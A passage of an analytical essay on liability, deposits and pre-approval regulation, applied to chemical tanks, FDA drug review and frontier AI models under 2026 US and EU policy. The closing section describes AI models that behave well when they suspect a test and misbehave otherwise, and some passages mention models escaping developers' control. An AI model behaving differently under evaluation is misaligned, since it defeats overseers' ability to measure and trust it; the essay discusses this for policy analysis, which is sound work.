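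The higher damages also encourage research that makes both kinds of accident less likely. If a change to the software reduces each risk by a tenth, society saves $15 per unit of driving and so does the maker. But research that prevents only the fleet-wide failure saves the maker nothing, because the maker's payments depend entirely on ordinary crashes. Chen and Hua conclude that liability can't achieve full efficiency in this case and that rules limiting the extreme risk can do better. Such a rule could require the maker to update its cars in small groups, so one faulty update can't disable them all.

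A developer would also suffer in a large enough catastrophe, but this may not restrain it if it is racing a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers of artificial general intelligence. Suppose deployment by either developer has a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 1,000, and deploying first brings an expected prize of 50. A developer that waits while its rival deploys expects to lose 100. If it deploys first, it expects the same loss but gains the prize. Deploying first is therefore better by 50, however large the catastrophe.

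A payment that only the deploying developer owes changes this comparison. In Tan's model, private liability of twice the loss to each developer removes the incentive to deploy when the expected result is harmful. So does sharing enough of the prize with the loser of the race. These results assume that the loser otherwise gets almost nothing and can't reduce the danger by waiting. Tan contrasts them with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe can lead both to hold back.

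Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential catastrophe, but argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers because they can't know whether a failure would be existential or smaller. That is plausible for disasters that leave courts working, but even then a developer can lose no more than its assets, which may be far less than the liability the model requires.

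### Collecting the money before deployment

A regulator could require a developer to deposit money before releasing a system, so that the developer couldn't spend it or move it elsewhere. For instance, the regulator could hold $10 billion for five years and return it if the system caused no serious harm. If the developer could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on the money, the deposit would cost it $500 million a year even if nothing went wrong. Like a minimum asset requirement, a deposit could exclude a small developer whose system poses little risk.

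Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors, who receive interest but lose the sum they put up if a specified disaster occurs. Insurers have used such bonds since the 1990s to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. If a developer had to raise $1 billion this way, investors who put the annual chance of disaster at 2 percent would want at least $20 million a year for the risk. Convincing them that the chance was only 1 percent would save the developer $10 million a year.

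The bond would reward safety only if investors could judge how safe the developer was. They can study a long record of hurricanes, but have no similar record of AI catastrophes. The bond could also weaken the developer's incentive to be safe once investors had set the interest rate, because the investors, not the developer, would lose the $1 billion.

Deposits and catastrophe bonds work best for disasters that leave people able to claim the money. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the developer would lose nothing more by forfeiting a deposit. To affect the developer's decision, the payment would have to be due earlier, for example as a non-refundable fee or a penalty for failing a safety test. Punitive damages for near-misses are another way to collect money while someone can still pay.

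To set a fee equal to the expected harm, someone must estimate the risk before release. For a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, the fee is $1 billion if the chance is one in 10,000 and $10 billion if it is one in 1,000. A regulator that can't tell which estimate is right will have the same difficulty deciding whether to permit the release.

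## How well reviewers decide and what waiting costs

A reviewer who misjudges a risk may permit a dangerous action or refuse a useful one, and every applicant has to wait for a decision. Requiring approval is worthwhile only if reviewers stop enough bad actions to outweigh these mistakes and delays.

### Adding up the costs

For an average application, approval costs society

c + t + rG + aL

Here c is the cost of the review and t is the cost of the delay. The chance of a false refusal is r, and G is the value society loses when a good action is refused. The chance of a false approval is a, and L is the loss from the bad action.

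Let b be the chance that an application is for a bad action. If everybody could go ahead without review, the average loss would be bL. Approval is therefore better than no control if

(b − a)L > c + t + rG

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents by stopping bad actions.

Suppose 1,000 firms a year each apply to fill a chemical tank. Twenty tanks would leak and cost society $5 million each, and each of the others is worth $200,000 to society. For each tank, the review costs $10,000 and the wait costs $20,000. The reviewer refuses 5 percent of the safe tanks and approves 20 percent of the leaky ones. The first column of the table shows this case, and each other column changes one number.

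| Cost in $ millions | 20 bad tanks | 5 bad tanks | 20 bad tanks, delay three times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delay | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| False refusals | 9.8 | 10 | 9.8 |
| False approvals | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total with approval | 59.8 | 45 | 99.8 |
| Total with no control | 100 | 25 | 100 |

In the first case, approval saves about $40 million. In the second, the reviewer is just as accurate, but bad tanks are so rare that approval costs more than the leaks would. In the third, the longer wait cancels almost all of the gain. If the threat of liability already keeps some firms from building bad tanks, approval prevents less harm.

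An agency can speed up its reviews by hiring more reviewers, which raises c and lowers t, or by skipping checks, which lowers both but leads to more mistakes. A finding that faster review helped or hurt is therefore hard to apply elsewhere without knowing how the agency became faster.

### Why reviewers lean toward refusal

If the reviewer cared equally about every loss, it would refuse a tank only when the tank's chance of being bad exceeded G/(G + L), which is 3.8 percent with the figures above. An average tank has a 2 percent chance of being bad, so without further evidence the reviewer should approve it.

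False approvals are much easier to see than false refusals. If an approved tank leaks, the neighbours know who permitted it, but if the reviewer refuses a good tank, the people who would have benefited may never hear of it. Likewise, when a patient dies of a disease while a useful drug awaits approval, the family may not know that the drug exists.

Suppose the reviewer therefore gives the value of a good tank only a tenth of its proper weight. It will then refuse any tank with more than a 0.4 percent chance of being bad, including the average tank. Asking for another study is also safer for the reviewer than deciding, because the applicant and the public bear most of the losses from the delay.

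This bias depends on who monitors the reviewer. Applicants complain about refusals, and a captured reviewer may favour the applicants. Reviewers may also lean toward approval when their superiors count completed approvals, as seems to happen in drug regulation.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, tested what happens when officials need less approval. Their field experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought ordinary supplies, such as paper, for public offices. The accountant general's office normally had to check the paperwork for a purchase before the government paid.

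The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group received more autonomy, including cash they could spend without the office's prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the office could demand. Another group could earn bonuses for good performance. A third received both, and the last continued as before.

Officers can pay less by buying worse goods, so the researchers recorded each item's features to compare prices for similar goods. Autonomy reduced prices by about 9 percent without reducing quality.

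Autonomy lowered prices more where the accountant general's office tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Where the office approved purchases promptly, autonomy did little to lower prices, but bonuses did. Bonuses had little effect where approvals were slow, probably because an officer can't easily bargain for a low price if the supplier expects to wait months for the money.

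These results are strong evidence against slow approval of routine purchases. They are weaker evidence against approval in general, because most of the gain came from escaping a bad reviewer, and because routine supplies are easy to check later and mistakes in buying them do little harm. But even the prompt offices don't seem to have saved the government much money, since prices did not rise when officers gained autonomy.

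VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article on the experiment, concludes that checking purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy with rigorous audits afterward. The experiment tested only the greater autonomy. Olken's study of Indonesian roads supports the use of audits, since less money went missing when villages knew an auditor would come.

### Faster review of new drugs

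The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made American drug companies pay fees when they applied for approval. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews, now six months for priority drugs and ten months for others. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the 1992 act and its renewals, with most of that effect in the first five years.

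Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the value of this earlier access with the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe. They used drug sales to estimate that companies gained $7 to $11 billion and consumers $7 to $20 billion from having drugs on the market sooner. They converted the total of $14 to $31 billion into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

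To measure the harm, they counted the drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to these drugs, assuming that faster review caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Both assumptions exaggerate the harm, so the finding that the gains were larger looks robust at first.

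But other assumptions favour speed. The estimate of harm leaves out drugs that stayed on the market, even if a slower review would have led to a safer dose or a clearer warning. The estimate of gains is based on what people paid, which overstates the benefit if doctors and patients expected too much from a new drug.

The comparison also depends on the value placed on a year of life, which the conversion from dollars implies is $100,000. At $300,000 a year, the upper bound on the harm would be worth $16.8 billion, more than the lowest estimate of the gain. Philipson and Sun give similar ranges, with gains of $18 to $31 billion against a safety cost of at most $5.6 to $16.6 billion. The 1992 act probably did more good than harm, but the margin could be much smaller than the main figures suggest. The fees helped the FDA pay for more reviewers, so the result doesn't show that the agency could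 safely have done less checking.

### Rushed decisions

A deadline can shorten the average review and still lead to bad decisions just before it expires. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for this effect in a 2008 study. Their data covered approval times for all new molecular entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The trade publication MM+M reports that 14 percent of the 97 drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others.

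These percentages represent only about 14 and 6 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result considerably. Drugs that take until the deadline may also be the harder cases. Later studies, including work by FDA economists, have challenged the finding.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators rushed approvals even when no formal deadline required it. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.6 percent of drug approvals, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

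Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. They were no more novel than the others, and the difference remained after adjusting for market size. Drugs whose deadlines fell in December did not have more adverse effects, which suggests that companies were not timing their weakest applications for that month. The most likely explanation is that reviewers were trying to finish pending applications before the end of the year.

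Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers in a hurry approve drugs rather than refuse them because people judge agencies by how many drugs they approve. That count is visible at once, while side effects may take years to appear. So a reviewer who fears blame for a disaster may still approve a drug too quickly in December.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure starts from 77 December approvals a year. If each produces 240 extra reports, and 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, the total is about 1,400 deaths. The estimate is rough because the drug may not have caused a reported death, and it leaves out patients whom the drugs helped. They acknowledge that hurried review could be beneficial if regulators are normally too cautious. But in that case regulators should relax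 the standard all year, not for one month. Cohen and colleagues suggest that agencies hold drugs approved in busy periods for a second look in January.

### Advice that shortens trials

Since 2012, the FDA has given promising drugs for serious diseases a Breakthrough Therapy Designation, which entitles the company to intensive advice from senior officials on how to design its trials. The drug must still meet the same standard for approval. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, matched designated drugs with similar drugs from before the programme, and compared the change over time with the change among other drugs. The designation shortened clinical development by 23 percent with no increase in adverse events per patient, and less experienced firms benefited most.

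Tyagi and Shah's *The Impact of Breakthrough Therapy Designation on Drug Safety* reached a different conclusion about safety after examining 327 drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2019. It linked the designation to 1,722 additional serious adverse events a year, according to New India Abroad's *New study flags safety risks in fasttrack drug approvals*. It also found that one of the FDA's existing tools for monitoring drugs after approval could offset much of the added risk, according to Gies College of Business (2026).

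Tyagi and Shah count serious events per drug in a year, while Chandra and colleagues count events per patient. If two drugs each cause serious events in 1 percent of patients, one with 50,000 patients will produce 500 events and one with 10,000 will produce 100. The risk per patient is more informative about whether the FDA approved unsafe drugs, so the evidence from Chandra and colleagues seems better on that question. One of their team works at the FDA, but others can check the method. The total per drug still matters for deciding how much monitoring an approved drug needs.

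### Who should look for hazards

Reviewers can decide well only if somebody investigates the danger. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) ask whether the firm or the regulator should do so. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. More investigation makes it more likely that everybody learns the harm early, but less likely that the firm finishes the product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market.

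Assessing harm should fall mainly to whoever can do it at lower cost. Figueroa and colleagues think this is the regulator in aerospace, where methods for assessing harm are well established, and the firm in digital platforms, which outsiders find hard to assess. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that the aerospace example is debatable.

Rules that give both sides the right incentives are difficult to write. Suppose a product earns the firm 10 and benefits consumers by 10. It should stay on the market if its harm is below 20. But the regulator in the model considers only consumers, so without fines it would ban the product if the harm were above 10. Fines make the regulator more lenient because the money goes to consumers, but it can't impose one until somebody has established the harm, and the fine can't exceed the firm's profit.

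First suppose the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 30. The average harm is 15, so an unexamined product should stay on the market while the regulator investigates. The regulator would prefer to ban it, so efficient rules must forbid bans without proof. But then the firm has no reason to look for harm, because it keeps selling the product and pays no fine if nobody learns anything, and evidence can only bring it a fine or a ban.

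Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be 5 or 45. The average is 25, so the regulator should ban the product unless somebody shows that the harm is only 5. Without a fine, the firm seems to have a strong reason to investigate, but the regulator has too little reason, because it counts a gain of only 5 from keeping the low-harm product, although society gains 15. A fine of 10 corrects this, but it takes all of the firm's profit, so the firm gains nothing by showing that the harm is low.

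A fine of 4 would leave the firm with a profit of 6, giving it a reason to investigate again. But the regulator would then count a gain of 9 instead of 15 and would investigate too little. Figueroa and colleagues prove that whenever the rules in their model make the regulator act efficiently, the firm does not investigate at all.

The best compromise depends on how dangerous the product is likely to be. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the product is worth 2 in total. When average harm is 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40 percent of its resources on investigation, but under the best rules it spends nothing, because getting it to investigate would distort the regulator's decisions too much. When average harm is 1.65, the best rules limit fines and let the regulator ban products without proof. The firm then spends 38 percent, close to the ideal 43 percent.

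Strict approval gets the firm to investigate, but it can go too far. Suppose the firm spends a share v of its resources on investigation, has a 1 − v chance of finishing the product, and has a v chance of learning its harm. If the regulator bans every product without evidence and investigates nothing itself, the firm's chance of having both a product and evidence is

v(1 − v)

This is largest when v is one-half, so the firm spends half its resources on investigation no matter how dangerous the product is. Its chance of having both is then only one in four. If the regulator could learn something useful itself, society would want the firm to spend less than half.

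Competition also affects how much firms investigate. When the better-developed product is almost sure to win the market, competing firms may spend nothing on looking for harm. When luck matters more, each firm investigates less than a monopolist would, but the chance that at least one finds the danger can be higher.

The model leaves out some reasons for a firm to investigate risks. It concerns products that nobody can easily change, whereas a firm that finds a faulty valve can replace it. Its fines also require proof of the harm and cannot exceed profit. If the firm had to pay for injuries whether or not anybody had investigated beforehand, ignorance would protect it much less. Figueroa and colleagues cite an earlier result by Shavell that strict liability can motivate firms to learn about risks. The model also assumes that the public learns whatever the firm finds. A firm that could hide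 bad results might investigate more but tell the regulator less.

### Which actions suit approval

Approval works best when actions are few, similar and well understood. If they are few, the agency has time to review each one carefully. If they are similar, it can compare a new application with earlier ones and see where its past decisions went wrong. It can also examine a standard design once and permit every copy, so 1,000 identical tanks need only one full review. If the danger is well understood, the reviewer wrongly approves fewer applications and wrongly rejects fewer.

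Approval works badly when actions are many, varied and urgent, because each one needs separate thought and the queue can grow quickly. Suppose a reviewer can decide ten applications a day on average. In a simple model with random arrivals and review times, an application takes one day on average if nine arrive each day, but ten days if 9.9 arrive. The reviewer can shorten the queue by looking less closely, as people do when they approve an AI system's permission requests without reading them, but applicants then wait for a check that catches very little.

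An agency can avoid some of this by reviewing only the riskiest applications. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tanks in the first example stand close to wells, including 16 of the 20 bad ones. If the agency reviews only those 100, with the same accuracy and cost per tank, reviews and delays cost $3 million instead of $30 million. The other four bad tanks go ahead without review, which costs $20 million. False approvals among the reviewed tanks cost another $16 million, and false refusals about $0.8 million. The total is about $40 million, compared with $60 million when the agency reviews every tank.

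## Approval and liability for the release of AI models

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a reviewer could study each model closely before release. But each model differs from the last, and researchers do not yet understand the worst dangers well, so the reviewer could easily be wrong. In 2026 American politicians and campaigners argued over whether to use licences, lawsuits or both, while the European Union was bringing in both kinds of rules.

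### Strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for liability in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. He wants courts to treat building and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the developer should have acted differently. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so under that rule a developer could follow the best current practice, release a dangerous model and owe nothing. Strict liability would make the developer consider the remaining danger when deciding whether to release the model.

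A developer can't pay damages larger than its assets, so Weil would add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have gone much worse. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one in ten chance of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. If the developer had to pay $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, its expected punitive damages would also be $1 billion.

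The method works only if warning accidents are fairly common. If a warning accident had a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the damages would have to be $1 trillion. The smaller accident must also have the same cause as the catastrophe, because a developer that learns to stop its model stealing passwords may have done nothing to reduce the risk from biological weapons. American law also restricts punitive damages. Weil would drop the requirement of outrageous conduct, but the Supreme Court's nine-to-one guideline would still allow only about $900 million after an accident that did $100 million of harm.

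The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill for American states that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wrote in July 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer is strictly liable if its model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can't escape liability by showing that the model acted on its own or against its design. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims can collect the full damages from any one of them. Businesses that only use the model are exempt, and developers can't shift the cost to them by contract.

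The thresholds create a problem for victims of scattered harm. The bill adds up deaths from a developer's models over any twelve months, so the family of one person who died after bad medical advice could in principle sue. But the family would have to find out that the developer's models had also caused at least 99 other deaths in that period, probably in other towns and from other illnesses. Other laws, including negligence, would still apply to the single death. The bill also covers only developers that have carried out a very large training run, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient, a company could stay below that threshold and still build a dangerous model.

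### How liability can discourage safety research

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence against scholars who want to replace it. One of his reasons is that frontier models benefit many people who don't pay the developer. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, including $2 billion for the developer, but would cause $3 billion in expected harm even if released carefully. Society would be better off with the model, but a strictly liable developer would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release it. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it. But the developer would also release the model if the expected harm were $12 billion, unless a court would treat the release itself as careless.

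Ramakrishnan would make negligence law easier to use against developers. When a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as breaking into a computer, he would let the victim go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help victims who cannot find out what went wrong inside a company.

But he thinks that no liability rule is enough, because liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their models or disclose what they find. A worrying test result may help a victim win in court. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 million of harm, and victims would have a 20 percent chance of proving the developer at fault. The developer expects to pay $200,000. Now suppose more testing would uncover a flaw that the developer could only partly fix, lowering the chance of harm to 0.6 percent. If the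 test records raised the victims' chance of winning to 60 percent, the developer would expect to pay $360,000. Testing would prevent $400,000 of expected harm, but it would raise the developer's expected payments by $160,000, even if the tests were free.

Strict liability weakens this effect, because victims don't need to prove fault. They still need to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer's records could help them do that. So the problem seems to exist under both rules, though nobody has measured its size for AI. It matters more for AI than for chemical tanks because much of the knowledge about a new model exists only inside the company that built it.

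Ramakrishnan therefore calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to make sure developers properly investigate and reduce the risks. A licence requirement could do this, but inspectors with access to developers' laboratories could do much of the same work. In a letter to the Senate in September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) likewise asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. It wanted experts to examine models before companies use them internally as well as before release. A permit required only for release would come too late if a model escaped its developer's control during testing.

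### The objections to a licence

Many opponents of a licence expect officials to use it for political ends. The libertarian Cato Institute argued in *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026) that requiring approval could lead to censorship and regulatory capture. Chatbots answer questions about politics, so a government that can block a model's release might demand friendlier answers. Milton made the same objection to licensing the press, and it is much stronger for a chatbot than for a chemical tank. The objection is weaker if the reviewer may consider only listed dangers, such as the ability to design a pathogen, and must give reasons that a court can check.

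Delay also does more harm when models go out of date quickly. If a model leads its competitors for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that time and a 90-day review takes up half. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) cites safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Nobody in Washington was proposing an AI review that long, which would amount to a ban.

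AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. Developers can't predict all their own models' mistakes, so it is unclear how officials could. The cost of compliance would also favour established companies. The difficulty of predicting mistakes is a good reason not to describe an approved model as safe, but a weaker reason not to test it, because a reviewer who can't find every danger may still find some that justify refusing approval.

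### From a voluntary test to approval in practice

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) opposed the idea, comparing it to the drug approvals that had held back promising medicines. The administration soon retreated. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), the Democratic congressman Liccardo called the administration's approach "whiplash-inducing".

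Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

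The order expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. Just Security explained that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from a statute. But a licence would need a way to measure dangerous abilities, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order provides for such measurement.

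Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026), a Cato Institute article, reports that Anthropic found this restriction too complex to enforce and shut the models down. The company said that officials had helped test the models beforehand and assured it they were safe. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private negotiations.

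On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the policy analyst Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took a similar view on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

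The government reversed the release of Fable, which was already on the market, while OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back before a broad release. The Fable withdrawal probably contributed to OpenAI's decision, since OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose access to its customers. A company that can't predict what will trigger a withdrawal has a strong reason to ask the government before releasing a model. An unpredictable power to undo releases can therefore work like an approval requirement, even though no legislature has passed one. Two models are not much evidence, however, and OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway.

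Londoño considers this worse than a formal licence because nobody outside knows what makes a model too dangerous or safe enough, and companies have no clear way to appeal. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner and Londoño come from opposite sides of American politics, but both want Congress to replace the arrangement with a statute. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, as long as it disclosed the decision and courts could review it.

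### Who has to go to court

Congress had several proposals to choose from. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would stop states from requiring tests before release, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In July, they introduced a version as the FRONTIER Act, under which independent evaluators would assess developers and their models. In September, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, together with a government power to block a release. A developer could challenge a block in federal court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

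Anthropic circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published on October 16. Under this draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only after persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

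Under the Senate plan, a developer that objects to a block has to sue, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the government to sue and lets the model stay in use until a judge acts. A ruling can take years, as in the FTC's case against Meta, which took nearly five. A judge can issue a temporary order much faster, but would then have to decide a difficult technical question quickly.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This objection seems a little unfair, because the court could not block anything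 without first finding a risk of catastrophe. But once it had found one, its explicit instructions would be to consider only the harm of blocking the model.

The evaluators are another weak point. They would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could choose and pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act would address this problem better by setting standards for evaluators. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and on models that escape control.

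By October 20, Anthropic had said it would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the committee chairman, told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic held up a deal, including its objection to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

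Some Democrats also wanted to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft House bill that would do this.

Campaigners could instead ask a court to stop developers from building more advanced models. Unlike a suit for damages, this wouldn't require waiting for a catastrophe or depend on the companies' ability to pay. But a judge would have to assess the danger of models that don't exist yet, without the technical staff that an agency has. The campaigners might also use company leaders' public warnings about AI as evidence. If that succeeded, other executives might keep their worries to themselves, the effect Ramakrishnan fears.

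### European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers before they sell a product but usually doesn't require an official to approve it. For example, the maker of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must check that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Most makers can do this check themselves. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states both backed a delay to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

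Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model. The European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. It can order a developer to withdraw a model and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU therefore sets a safety standard and reviews compliance later, so a dangerous model can stay on the market until the Commission acts.

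In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims obtain evidence from developers and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes death, injury, property damage or loss of data, the maker must pay even if it was careful. When the technology makes a defect or its effects too difficult to prove, a court can presume them if the victim shows that they are likely.

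A maker can usually escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer therefore gains little by skipping a well-known safety test, because any defect the test would have revealed was discoverable. But the developer has less reason to invent a better test, since it could reveal defects for which the developer would otherwise not be liable.

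### Tracing the harm and paying for it

Someone who loses money to a convincing fake message may never learn that AI wrote it, or whose model was used. A criminal can use one model to find victims and another to write to them. The Future of Life Institute's rule that victims can collect from any developer in the chain helps when one model was built from another, but not when nobody knows which model to investigate. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, its logs may record who asked for what, so requiring developers to keep logs would make it more likely that harm can be traced to the developer responsible.

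A disaster with hundreds of deaths would attract a thorough investigation, so victims would have a better chance of finding the cause. They might still struggle to show that the model made a difference. If someone used AI to plan an attack, the developer could argue that the same advice was available in a library.

Damages from a large disaster can also exceed a developer's assets. If a court values a life at $10 million, damages for 100 deaths would be $1 billion, which the richest developers could pay. Damages for a pandemic that killed a million people would be $10 trillion, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of that. Compulsory insurance or higher damages for ordinary accidents, as in Chen and Hua's model, could make up only part of the difference.

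The Future of Life Institute's bill also applies to a parent company only if the parent has day-to-day authority over the development or release of models. This resembles the test in *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries polluted more after that decision. A rich parent could avoid the bill's rule by setting up a small company to build risky models and staying out of its daily decisions. A rule based on the parent's overall control would be harder to avoid.

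### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download a copy, change it and remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable, although this hurts businesses that rely on the model.

| | Private weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
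| Withdrawing the model | The developer can cut off access | Copies remain in use |
| Fixing a safeguard | The developer can update it for all users | Users can ignore the update |
| Tracing misuse | The developer can keep logs | Users control any logs |

In the two-period model, publishing weights makes k so high that the release cannot be undone, so a release that would be worth trying if it were easy to undo may not be worth trying at all. The reviewer should therefore ask for more evidence before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model through its own service.

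Anthropic's draft would be a poor fit for the decision to publish a model's weights because it requires an imminent risk. When a developer publishes weights, there may not yet be anyone planning to misuse them, and a court order can't recall the copies once there is.

Liability is also an imperfect control on published models. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer pay for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the published model or its descendants cause within five years. This gives a rich developer good reason to think carefully before publishing. But copies can last longer than five years, and a small laboratory that publishes a powerful model may have almost no assets to pay damages with. The European product liability rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

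Approval before publication can work even when the developer is too poor to pay damages or the misuse can't be traced. But it also sacrifices benefits, because published weights let outside researchers study a model and small businesses adapt it cheaply. And if a developer in another country has already published a similar model, a refusal prevents little harm. A sensible compromise is to release the model through the developer's own service first, as in other staged releases, and decide about the weights once there is evidence from use. Unpublished weights carry some of the same risk, because a thief can copy them and the developer can't get them back.

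### When a model suspects a test

A review before release is useful only if the model behaves the same way during testing as it does afterward. But some models write in their reasoning that the task may be a test.

A model may mention that it could be in a test without behaving any better because of it. But suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves 5 percent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90 percent of the tests it is given, it will suspect nothing in only 100 out of 1,000, and will misbehave in about five of those. The reviewer would estimate that the model misbehaves 0.5 percent of the time. If it rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, it would actually misbehave close to 5 percent of the time there.

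This also makes it hard to compare two versions of a model. If the newer version misbehaves less often in tests, it may have improved, or it may more often treat its situation as a test. The tests alone can't show how much of the difference would remain in ordinary use.

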